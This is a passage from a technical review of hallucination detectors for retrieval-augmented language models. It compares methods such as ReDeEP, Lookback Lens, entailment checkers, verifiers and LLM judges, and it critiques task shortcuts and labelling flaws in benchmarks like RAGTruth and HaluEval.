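Sun and colleagues first compared the scores of Llama 2 7B's supported and hallucinated answers in RAGTruth's training set. The external context score was higher on average for supported answers in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Parametric knowledge scores in the later layers were higher for hallucinated answers.

The 1,006 heads are much weaker evidence than 1,006 separate tests would be. Their scores all compare the same answer tokens with averages drawn from the same source tokens, so any general difference between the two groups of answers could shift nearly every score. For example, the hallucinated group contains a larger share of business descriptions, and the format of their source data could cause such a shift.

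The researchers also examined which part of the source the model attended to most when it hallucinated. They used GPT-4o to judge whether that part contained the information needed to expose the error, and it did in 77.5% of cases. They conclude that the model usually attends to the right text but loses the information later. If so, a detector that measures only how much attention the source receives should miss many errors.

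A correlation can't show whether these parts of the model affect its answers, so the researchers intervened on them. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five feed-forward networks by ten. As controls, they did the same to nearby heads in the same layers and to networks in adjacent layers. Intervening on the implicated parts changed the model's loss on supported answers significantly more than intervening on the controls did. The loss is higher when the model assigns those answers a lower probability.

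This is good evidence that the implicated parts matter when the model writes a supported answer. It doesn't show that they cause the errors the model makes on its own, and a tenfold increase is probably far outside a network's normal range. It also doesn't test the two scores. *LUMINA* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, objects that the scores correlate with hallucination but nobody had checked that they measure use of the source and of stored knowledge. *FACTUM* (2026) adds that the logit lens doesn't reliably show what a hidden state contains.

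One of Sun and colleagues' own results raises the same doubt. They selected supported answers to questions that the model could also answer without the document, so it clearly had the relevant knowledge. Yet the parametric knowledge score was lower for these answers than for hallucinated ones. Perhaps the score rises whenever the networks change the prediction a lot, whatever the reason.

### ReDeEP's results

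Sun and colleagues compared ReDeEP with other detectors on RAGTruth and on Dolly, a smaller set of summarisation, question-answering and information extraction tasks with accurate sources. The table gives the AUROCs. RAGAS uses GPT-4o mini to check each statement in the answer against the source, and SAPLMA is a probe trained on labelled answers.

| Detector | RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | RAGTruth, Llama 3 8B | Dolly, Llama 2 7B | Dolly, Llama 2 13B | Dolly, Llama 3 8B |
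|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 | – | 0.62 | 0.68 | – | 0.59 |
| EigenScore | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| P(True) | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| RAGAS | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| ReDeEP, tokens | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
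| ReDeEP, chunks | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

(The table omits perplexity for Llama 2 13B because the paper prints exactly the same figures for it as for the 7B model, which looks like a copying error.)

On RAGTruth, the better version of ReDeEP beats EigenScore by 0.10 to 0.16 AUROC, but the semantic entropy probe by only 0.02 to 0.05. With 450 test answers per model, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.045. Comparing detectors on the same answers reduces this uncertainty, but the smallest of these leads could still be due to chance.

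On Dolly, only the chunk version clearly leads. The token version, which uses only the model's internals, does about as well as EigenScore. The Dolly results are imprecise because the published recall figures imply that Llama 2 7B gave only about 57 bad answers.

### Entropy and statistical dependence

Other papers, including *InterpDetect* (2025) and *SEReDeEP*, build on ReDeEP's two scores. *SEReDeEP* computes both scores from semantic entropy probes. Its context score compares the predicted entropy at the current token with that at the source tokens that receive the most attention. Its knowledge score is the change in predicted entropy across a feed-forward network.

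Semantic entropy describes a set of answers to a prompt, so it is unclear what the entropy of a single source token would mean. The method's training targets are also unusual, as they come from prompting two other language models. Adding semantic entropy made little difference to the ranking of answers on RAGTruth, where *SEReDeEP* reports AUROCs of 0.78, 0.70 and 0.78 for three models, compared with 0.78, 0.70 and 0.76 for ReDeEP.

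*HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) introduces HIDE, a detector that measures how strongly the answer's hidden states depend on the prompt's. HIDE selects up to 20 keywords from the prompt and up to 20 from the answer, and takes their hidden states at the middle layer. It then computes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion between the two sets, which is 0 when two quantities are statistically independent. HIDE treats a low value as a sign of hallucination. It needs only one answer and no training.

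This criterion normally compares natural pairs, such as the height and weight of the same person. A keyword in the prompt has no natural partner in the answer, so it is hard to say what kind of dependence HIDE measures. The score is also sensitive to length, and a one-token answer always gets 0, even if correct.

With Llama 3 8B, HIDE outperformed EigenScore on two reading comprehension datasets that supply a passage, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.67 on SQuAD and 0.70 against 0.54 on RACE. But it also led by 0.79 to 0.64 on Natural Questions, which has no passage, so its advantage may have little to do with use of a source. On TriviaQA, also without a passage, it trailed by 0.66 to 0.81. Chatterjee and colleagues labelled answers by their similarity to a reference answer, so none of these figures directly measures whether a source supports the answer.

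### A shortcut through the task

ReDeEP's published results combine all three RAGTruth tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues ran the token version on each task separately:

| Model | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The combined AUROC can be higher than all three separate ones because it also compares answers from different tasks. In the test set for Llama 2 7B, 123 of the 150 business descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 103 of the other 300 answers. If we pair every answer that contains a hallucination with every one that doesn't, only 27% of the pairs come from the same task. The figures imply that ReDeEP ranks about 55% of the same-task pairs correctly, but about 80% of the pairs from different tasks.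 Most of its success therefore comes from giving business descriptions higher scores than summaries and answers to questions.

To show how well this alone can predict bad answers, Dubanowska and colleagues built a classifier that ignores the answer and flags every business description. With Llama 2 7B, it catches 54% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 12% of the good ones. Its AUROC is 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP's token version and 0.71 for the semantic entropy probe. With Llama 2 13B, the classifier reaches 0.81 and ReDeEP 0.82.

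In their view, this spurious correlation between task and label largely drives the leading results on RAGTruth. The prompts for business descriptions contain JSON data, with braces and field names, and a linear probe could identify these prompts perfectly from the model's final hidden state. The probe result shows only that information about the task is available to a detector. The results for separate tasks are better evidence that ReDeEP benefits from it.

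ReDeEP probably detects more than the type of task, since its AUROC on questions was at least 0.60 with all three models. Its AUROC of 0.40 on data-to-text is weak evidence that it ranks answers backwards there, because the test included only 27 good answers and the margin of error is about 0.12.

With Llama 2 7B, a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state beat ReDeEP on all three tasks, with AUROCs of 0.69 on questions, 0.66 on data-to-text and 0.64 on summaries. With Llama 3 8B, it was far ahead on questions, at 0.88, but slightly behind on the other two. The regression trains on labelled answers, while ReDeEP uses labels only to choose its settings, so the comparison somewhat favours the regression. Even so, these results give little reason to think ReDeEP's more elaborate scores are necessary.

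Sun and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their results on Dolly could support one, since RAGTruth's mix of tasks can't explain them, but their clear lead there came from the chunk version of ReDeEP, which also compares texts. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on part of Dolly, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.57 and logistic regression had 0.81.

The same shortcut affects newer work, and combining answers from several models strengthens the shortcut. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) runs a separate open model over a finished answer and trains a detector on that model's hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also reads the hidden states of a model that did not write the answer. This approach has the advantage of working on answers from closed models such as GPT-4. The Proxy Analyzers detector reached an AUROC of 0.83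 on RAGTruth, about 0.10 above ReDeEP.

That figure seems to combine answers from all six models, whose hallucination rates range from 5% for GPT-4 on questions to 95% for Llama 2 13B on business descriptions. Based on the counts Niu and colleagues report for the whole dataset, a score that used only the task and which model wrote the answer would have an AUROC of 0.84. Separate figures for each model on each task would show how much the proxy's hidden states add.

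### Transfer to new data

A detector that has learned a shortcut in one dataset should do worse on another where the shortcut is missing. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, using answers from Llama 2 7B. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.69 when trained on SQuAD. SAPLMA reached 0.55. ReDeEP had 0.52 both in this test and in the paper's ordinary SQuAD test, so a failure to transfer does not fully explain its low score.

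ReDeEP's performance on Dolly also depended on its settings. With Llama 3 8B, its AUROC was 0.62 when the researchers chose the settings on Dolly and 0.50 when they chose them on RAGTruth. Within RAGTruth, probes trained on one task and tested on another mostly scored between 0.45 and 0.65.

Moving from RAGTruth to SQuAD is a demanding test because it changes both the task and the answer length. It also changes what counts as a bad answer, since a language model graded the SQuAD answers against reference answers. A detector could fail this test and still work on new documents of a familiar type.

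Some of the probe results may also be too low. Several AUROCs are exactly 0.5 where the classifier flagged every answer, which suggests that the researchers computed them from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the probe's scores. If a probe's scores all rise on new data, it may flag every answer but still rank the worst ones highest, and an AUROC computed from verdicts would miss that ranking. This doesn't seem to affect SAPLMA, which had AUROCs other than 0.5 even where it flagged every answer, but SAPLMA also transferred poorly. Dubanowska and colleagues acknowledge that other pairs of datasets or narrower definitions of hallucination might give better results.

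*Lookback Lens*, a detector they did not test, had transferred better a year earlier. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measure how each head divides its attention between the source and the answer so far. For each head, the lookback ratio is

average attention per source token / (average per source token + average per answer token).

For example, if a 500-token source receives 60% of the attention and the 20 tokens already written receive 40%, the averages per token are 0.0012 and 0.02, and the ratio is 0.06. The detector averages each head's ratio over a stretch of the answer and feeds the results from all 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B into a logistic regression.

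GPT-4o marked the unsupported spans in the training answers, and its labels agreed with human judgement 97% of the time on 70 summaries. An attention-based detector trained on question answering had an AUROC of 0.91 on questions and 0.85 on news summaries. When trained on summaries, it had an AUROC of 0.89 on summaries and 0.82 on questions. A probe on hidden states transferred about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.85, so attention was not clearly the better signal in this test.

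These results depend on the suspicious passages being marked in advance. When Chuang and colleagues divided the answers into eight-token windows, as a practical detector would have to, transfer scores fell to 0.66 in both directions for the lookback ratio, and to 0.58 and 0.59 for the hidden-state probe. Even these lower scores for the lookback ratio are better than most of those in the later study. Position in the answer may explain some of the ratio's performance, because the ratio depends on how much the model has already written, and Niu and colleagues found more hallucinations towards the end of summaries and answers to questions.

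In a further experiment, the detector could not rely on shortcuts based on the task or the document. While the model wrote a summary, the researchers repeatedly sampled eight short continuations and kept the one that the detector rated most likely to be supported. The share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. When the hidden-state probes chose the continuations, the share was between 47.5% and 48.9%, so sampling extra text was not enough to produce the gain. The eight continuations in each set came from the same article, so the detector must have picked up some difference between better and worse continuations.

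Many kinds of detector do worse on longer documents. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark with longer sources than RAGTruth. ReDeEP's F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.63 on RAGTruth to 0.54 on TRIVIA+ with Llama 2 7B, and from 0.61 to 0.53 with the 13B model. F1 depends on how common bad answers are, so scores on the two datasets are not strictly comparable. But within TRIVIA+, F1 for the study's five main detectors was also 0.09 to 0.23 lower on sources of more than 5,000 characters than on short ones.

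A detector also has to work whether or not the source agrees with what the model learned in training. *RAGognizer* (2026), which trains a detector as part of the language model, tests detectors on sources that agree with the model's knowledge, sources that contradict it, and prompts with no source. Most detectors did well when the source agreed with the model. All did much worse without a source, where RAGognizer's own AUROC was 0.69. So what these detectors learn about unsupported answers carries over only partly to answers from memory.

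## Checking the answer's text against the source

The detectors described so far look for signs of an unsupported answer in a model's behaviour, across several samples or inside its layers. Comparing the answer directly with the source can expose an unsupported answer even when the model repeats it in every sample. Most of these checks need only the text, so they also work on answers from closed models.

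### Embeddings, entailment models, verifiers and judges

The comparison that takes the least compute uses a text encoder, a model that computes embeddings. The cosine similarity between the answer's embedding and the source's roughly measures how close the two are in subject. A system can compute the source's embedding in advance, so each answer needs only one short pass through the encoder. But this comparison can miss a wrong detail, because "open from 8" and "open from 9" are likely to have almost the same embedding.

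The entailment models that semantic entropy uses to compare answers can also estimate whether a source passage entails a sentence of the answer. Long documents have to be split into passages, so one method scores each sentence by its highest entailment probability from any passage, then gives the answer the score of its lowest-scoring sentence. If an answer's two sentences score 0.9 and 0.2, the answer scores 0.2. This method can wrongly reject a sentence that combines facts from two passages, because neither passage entails it alone.

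A verifier is a model trained to decide whether a document supports a statement. One of the best known is MiniCheck 7B. According to *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), its developers fine-tuned a general 7-billion-parameter model on 14,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset and 21,000 synthetic ones written by Llama 3.1 405B. AlignScore is a smaller verifier.

An LLM judge is a general language model that receives the source and the answer, with an instruction to check whether the source supports the answer. It needs no special training, but it usually takes more computation than a verifier.

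### The "semantic illusion"

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) argues that embeddings and entailment models are not enough to check answers in retrieval-augmented generation. The main test averages the embedding distance between the answer and the closest document, one minus the entailment score described above, and the share of the answer's content words with no similar word in the source.

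Sinha sets the threshold using known hallucinations, up to about 600 per dataset, so that 95% of them score above it. This method, a form of conformal prediction, ensures that the detector will catch about 95% of new hallucinations of the same kind. It does not limit how many good answers the detector flags, so a detector that flagged everything would also meet the target.

| Dataset | Origin of the hallucinations | Hallucinations caught | Good answers wrongly flagged |
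|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models answering from a source | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 writing biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

These figures come from the first version of the paper. The latest version, posted a day later, repeats the 0% and 100% and adds that Sinha found an AUROC of 0.81 for entailment models on HaluEval. A detector can have that AUROC and still flag every good answer when its threshold is set to catch 95% of hallucinations. If slightly more than 5% of hallucinations score below all the good answers, the threshold must also lie below all the good answers, yet the AUROC could be almost 0.95. The 100% therefore reflects the 5% of hallucinations that are hardest to detect.

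Even with a less demanding detection target, the averaged score flagged 90% of HaluEval's good answers while catching 81% of the hallucinations. Sinha made better use of entailment by imitating *HALT-RAG* (2025), which feeds the outputs of two entailment models and some simple word-level features into a trained classifier. Sinha's version flagged 57% of good answers while catching 93% of hallucinations.

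Sinha also tried GPT-4o mini as a judge on 200 HaluEval answers, at a total cost of about two cents. It wrongly flagged only 7 of the 100 good answers, and Sinha concludes that reasoning can solve a task that embeddings cannot. But the judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations, short of the 95% required of the other methods, and its one-word verdicts provide no threshold that could be adjusted to reach that rate. Sinha estimates that embeddings set to catch 67% of hallucinations would still flag about 78% of good answers, so the judge was clearly better on this dataset.

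The 78% is also worse than chance. A detector that flagged two thirds of answers at random would catch 67% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag 67% of the good answers. If embeddings could not distinguish good answers from bad ones, as Sinha argues, the two rates should be about equal. Something about HaluEval's good answers seems to make them look less like the source.

### How HaluEval's errors were made

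Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write the errors in *HaluEval*. They gave it a question, a passage and the right answer, and asked for an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". They used two styles of instruction, and ChatGPT then chose the more plausible of the two answers. The errors are therefore harder to detect than swapped answers. Sinha calls them real hallucinations, unlike the swapped answers, but they are not a sample of the mistakes that models make in normal use.

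The instructions allowed a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, and the wrong answers are indeed longer. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that choosing the shorter answer picks the right one 95.9% of the time. A classifier based only on which words an answer contains reaches an AUROC of 0.966. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, get 0.98 from word overlap with the reference answer, though using the reference answer gives any measure an advantage.

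So HaluEval's good and bad answers are easy to tell apart, but not by how close they are to the source. Answer length might explain why embeddings did worse than chance. A one-word answer such as "Conservative" gives an encoder little to match with a passage, while a wrong answer in a full sentence can repeat several of the passage's words. This is a guess, since Sinha does not report results by length.

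*Semantic Grounding Index* (Marin, 2025) did find large differences between HaluEval's two groups of answers, using five embedding models. The index divides the answer's distance from the question by its distance from the source, and hallucinated answers tended to be close to the question. But a longer answer that restates the question would produce the same pattern, so the differences may be another effect of how the dataset was built.

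The judge's task was also flawed because Sinha's prompt gives the document and the response but not the question. One HaluEval question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the wrong one is "Labour Party". If the response is just "Labour Party" and the question is missing, the judge has no claim to compare with the passage. This may account for some of the hallucinations the judge missed.

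RAGTruth provides better evidence for Sinha's argument, because its errors come from models answering from a source. The averaged score flagged 57 of the 65 good answers there, only slightly fewer than random flagging would at the same threshold. This is unsurprising, because the method compares the whole answer with the document, and one wrong detail hardly changes a long summary's embedding. However, Sinha reports the judge's results only for HaluEval, so the study does not show that a judge would do better on RAGTruth.

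Sinha also argues that embeddings will work less well as models improve, because better models make errors that stay closer to the source. The argument rests partly on a claim that scores on WikiBio are "reversed" compared with HaluEval, but the paper's own figures show that hallucinations have the higher average score on both datasets (0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio, and 0.332 against 0.302 on HaluEval). The gap is larger on WikiBio, but only about 19 of its 238 biographies were free of hallucinations. On RAGTruth, there is no sign of a trend, as the share of good answers flagged was about the same for OpenAI's models (89%), Llama 2 (86%) and Mistral (88%).

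None of this tests EigenScore, which measures the spread of several answers in the hidden states of the model that wrote them. Sinha's embeddings come from separate text encoders and compare one answer with the source. The study also lists a "ReDeEP style" detector that flagged every good answer. Its failure is not evidence about ReDeEP, because it leaves out ReDeEP's two scores and instead compares attention to the document with attention to the answer itself, which is closer to Lookback Lens.

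### Scoring the answer with and without the source

Another method uses a language model's probabilities. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, has a model process a finished answer twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. For each sentence, the score is the average over its tokens of

ln P(token | question, source) − ln P(token | question).

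A low score counts as a warning. Suppose the clinic's notice raises the probability of "9" from 0.2 to 0.9 and lowers that of "8" from 0.3 to 0.05. The difference in log probability is 1.50 for "9" and −1.79 for "8". If an answer contains a made-up closing time, the notice may not change that answer's probability, in which case the difference is 0. The earlier method of comparing entropies with and without the source could not separate these cases, because entropy does not show which answer the source made more likely.

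A supported answer can also get a low score. If the model already gave "9" a probability of 0.9 from its training, and the notice raises it to 0.95, the difference is only 0.05. The method needs token probabilities, but they can come from any model. None of Bouke's six scoring models had written the answers, so the method also works on text from closed models.

Bouke compared the method with entailment models, verifiers and a judge on the same sentences. The table gives AUROCs for finding unsupported sentences, using the better version of each verifier.

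| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference with and without the source | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| The same plus other features and a trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Entailment model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| LLM judge, 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

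Context sensitivity clearly beat perplexity on RAGTruth (0.657), but the best verifier and the judge were more accurate. All the methods did worst on RAGBench. Bouke suggests that models can often answer its questions from memory, so removing the source changes little. That explains the first two rows but not why the verifiers also did badly. The source texts are also long, and Bouke had to truncate some.

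These results hold within each task, whereas ReDeEP's results on RAGTruth depend on mixing tasks. With the trained classifier, the AUROC was 0.80 on questions, 0.78 on summaries and 0.74 on descriptions of businesses. Scoring each sentence separately also helped. When every sentence received the average score of its answer, the simple difference fell from 0.745 to 0.690 on RAGTruth.

The version that uses the least computation runs a 1.5-billion-parameter model and takes about 429 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, one forty-seventh of what the judge takes. Its AUROC on RAGTruth is 0.717. MiniCheck is a more relevant comparison than the judge because it takes only 717 billion operations, and its AUROC of 0.831 is 0.11 higher for about 1.7 times the computation. The version with the trained classifier takes about 25 times as much computation as MiniCheck and is still less accurate.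 Context sensitivity therefore makes most sense when no suitable verifier exists, for example in a language or field that verifiers were not trained on, though Bouke tested only English.

The method can also be used to find evidence for a sentence, by removing one part of the source at a time to see which removal lowers the sentence's probability the most. Three annotators checked 120 supported sentences and judged that the part found this way fully supported the sentence for 58% of them and at least partly supported it for 82.5%.

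Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran 22 detectors on RAGTruth, most of which use hidden states, token probabilities or agreement between samples. Every AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.57. The gap between these detectors and the source checks is large, but its size is uncertain because they scored whole answers and tested only about 100 of them, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.12.

### Where verifiers and judges fail

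*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) tested hallucination measures on text from 37 language models. Many of the measures often disagreed with human judgement. GPT-4 as a judge did best overall, but that alone does not make it reliable.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports recent error rates on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 datasets. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability, and a leading general-purpose model as a judge. They sell the system in the last row, which combines all three.

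| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89% | 67% |
| Decision model B | 88% | 66% |
| General-purpose judge (sample of 2,992 claims) | 80% | 80% |
| Combined system | 82% | 77% |

The decision models missed a third of the unsupported claims, about the same share as GPT-4o mini missed on HaluEval. They did much worse on summaries of full-length news articles, where one caught only 21 of 57 and the other 19. The combined system caught 33, partly because it read the summaries one sentence at a time, which can isolate a single wrong detail. But its overall balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) was only 0.4 percentage points above the judge's on the same sample, well within the margin of error.

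None of these checkers would have met Sinha's 95% target at the settings used. Of the combined system and the two decision models, the combined system had the highest detection rate on any dataset. It caught 93% of the unsupported claims from Wikipedia but wrongly rejected 29% of the supported ones. The decision models could catch more with a lower threshold, but would also raise more false alarms.

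False alarms matter because supported claims usually outnumber unsupported ones. In the RAGTruth part of the test, decision model A accepted 92.7% of 15,102 supported claims and caught 78.9% of 1,269 unsupported ones. It therefore raised about 1,100 false alarms and 1,000 correct warnings, so more than half of its warnings were wrong.

Verifiers also struggle with claims that require several steps of reasoning. Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck 7B with o1, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model given nine worked examples. On statements from LLM-AggreFact, MiniCheck had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements) of 82.0, and o1 had 85.4. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Training a model of similar size on synthetic multi-step examples raised its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0,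 so part of the weakness comes from the training data.

The human labels in these tests are not fully reliable either. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a checker had to know that "Red Devils" and "United" can both mean Manchester United. The source doesn't say this, so people may reasonably disagree about whether it supports the claim. After the researchers corrected or removed these examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models.

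However, their procedure may somewhat favour general language models, because they looked for bad labels only where at least one of four such models disagreed with the human annotators. If all four agreed with a wrong label, the error remained.

### Adding a disagreement score

Combining a source check with a disagreement score could help most when the aim is to find false answers, because a supported answer can still be wrong. The source may contain an error, or the model may pick a name from the source that does not answer the question.

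*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* combines AlignScore with separate uncertainty scores for supported and unsupported answers. Its detector, FRANQ, uses the identity

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported).

For short answers, the uncertainty score in the supported case is semantic entropy. Both uncertainty scores need some labelled answers for calibration. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for finding false answers, averaged over four question sets. (These figures depend on how common false answers are, so they are not comparable with AUROCs.)

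| Model | AlignScore | Semantic entropy | Best single score | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.415 | 0.613 | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| Llama 8B | 0.432 | 0.637 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.666 | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.711 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.376 | 0.466 | 0.467 | 0.496 |

FRANQ scored highest with every model, but its lead over the best single score was at most 0.03. AlignScore did worse than semantic entropy with three of the four models, which is understandable because the labels record whether an answer is true, not whether the source supports it.

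In another test with Llama 3B, the researchers put plausible factual errors into half of the retrieved passages. AlignScore scored 0.659 and semantic entropy 0.780. A source check accepts a false answer if the model copied it from a false passage. The probability that the model assigned to its answer without the passages did better, at 0.801, and FRANQ reached 0.813 when it used that probability for supported answers.

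There is less reason to expect that adding a disagreement score to a source check will help when the aim is to find unsupported answers. Soudani and colleagues improved semantic entropy by weighting it with MiniCheck, but they did not report how MiniCheck did alone. Bouke tested adding a second signal to source checks, but used context sensitivity rather than disagreement. On RAGTruth, this raised the AUROC of the weaker checkers by 0.03 to 0.07 but did not improve the judge or the best version of MiniCheck. A disagreement score might likewise add little to a strong checker.

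It makes more sense to run the verifier on every answer than to save computation by running it only on answers with high semantic entropy. If a model answers "8" ten times while the notice says 9, its semantic entropy is low, so the selective system would never check the answer. In the FRANQ tests, AlignScore took half a second per answer, while writing a single answer took 2.2 seconds, so verifying one answer should take less time than sampling ten more.
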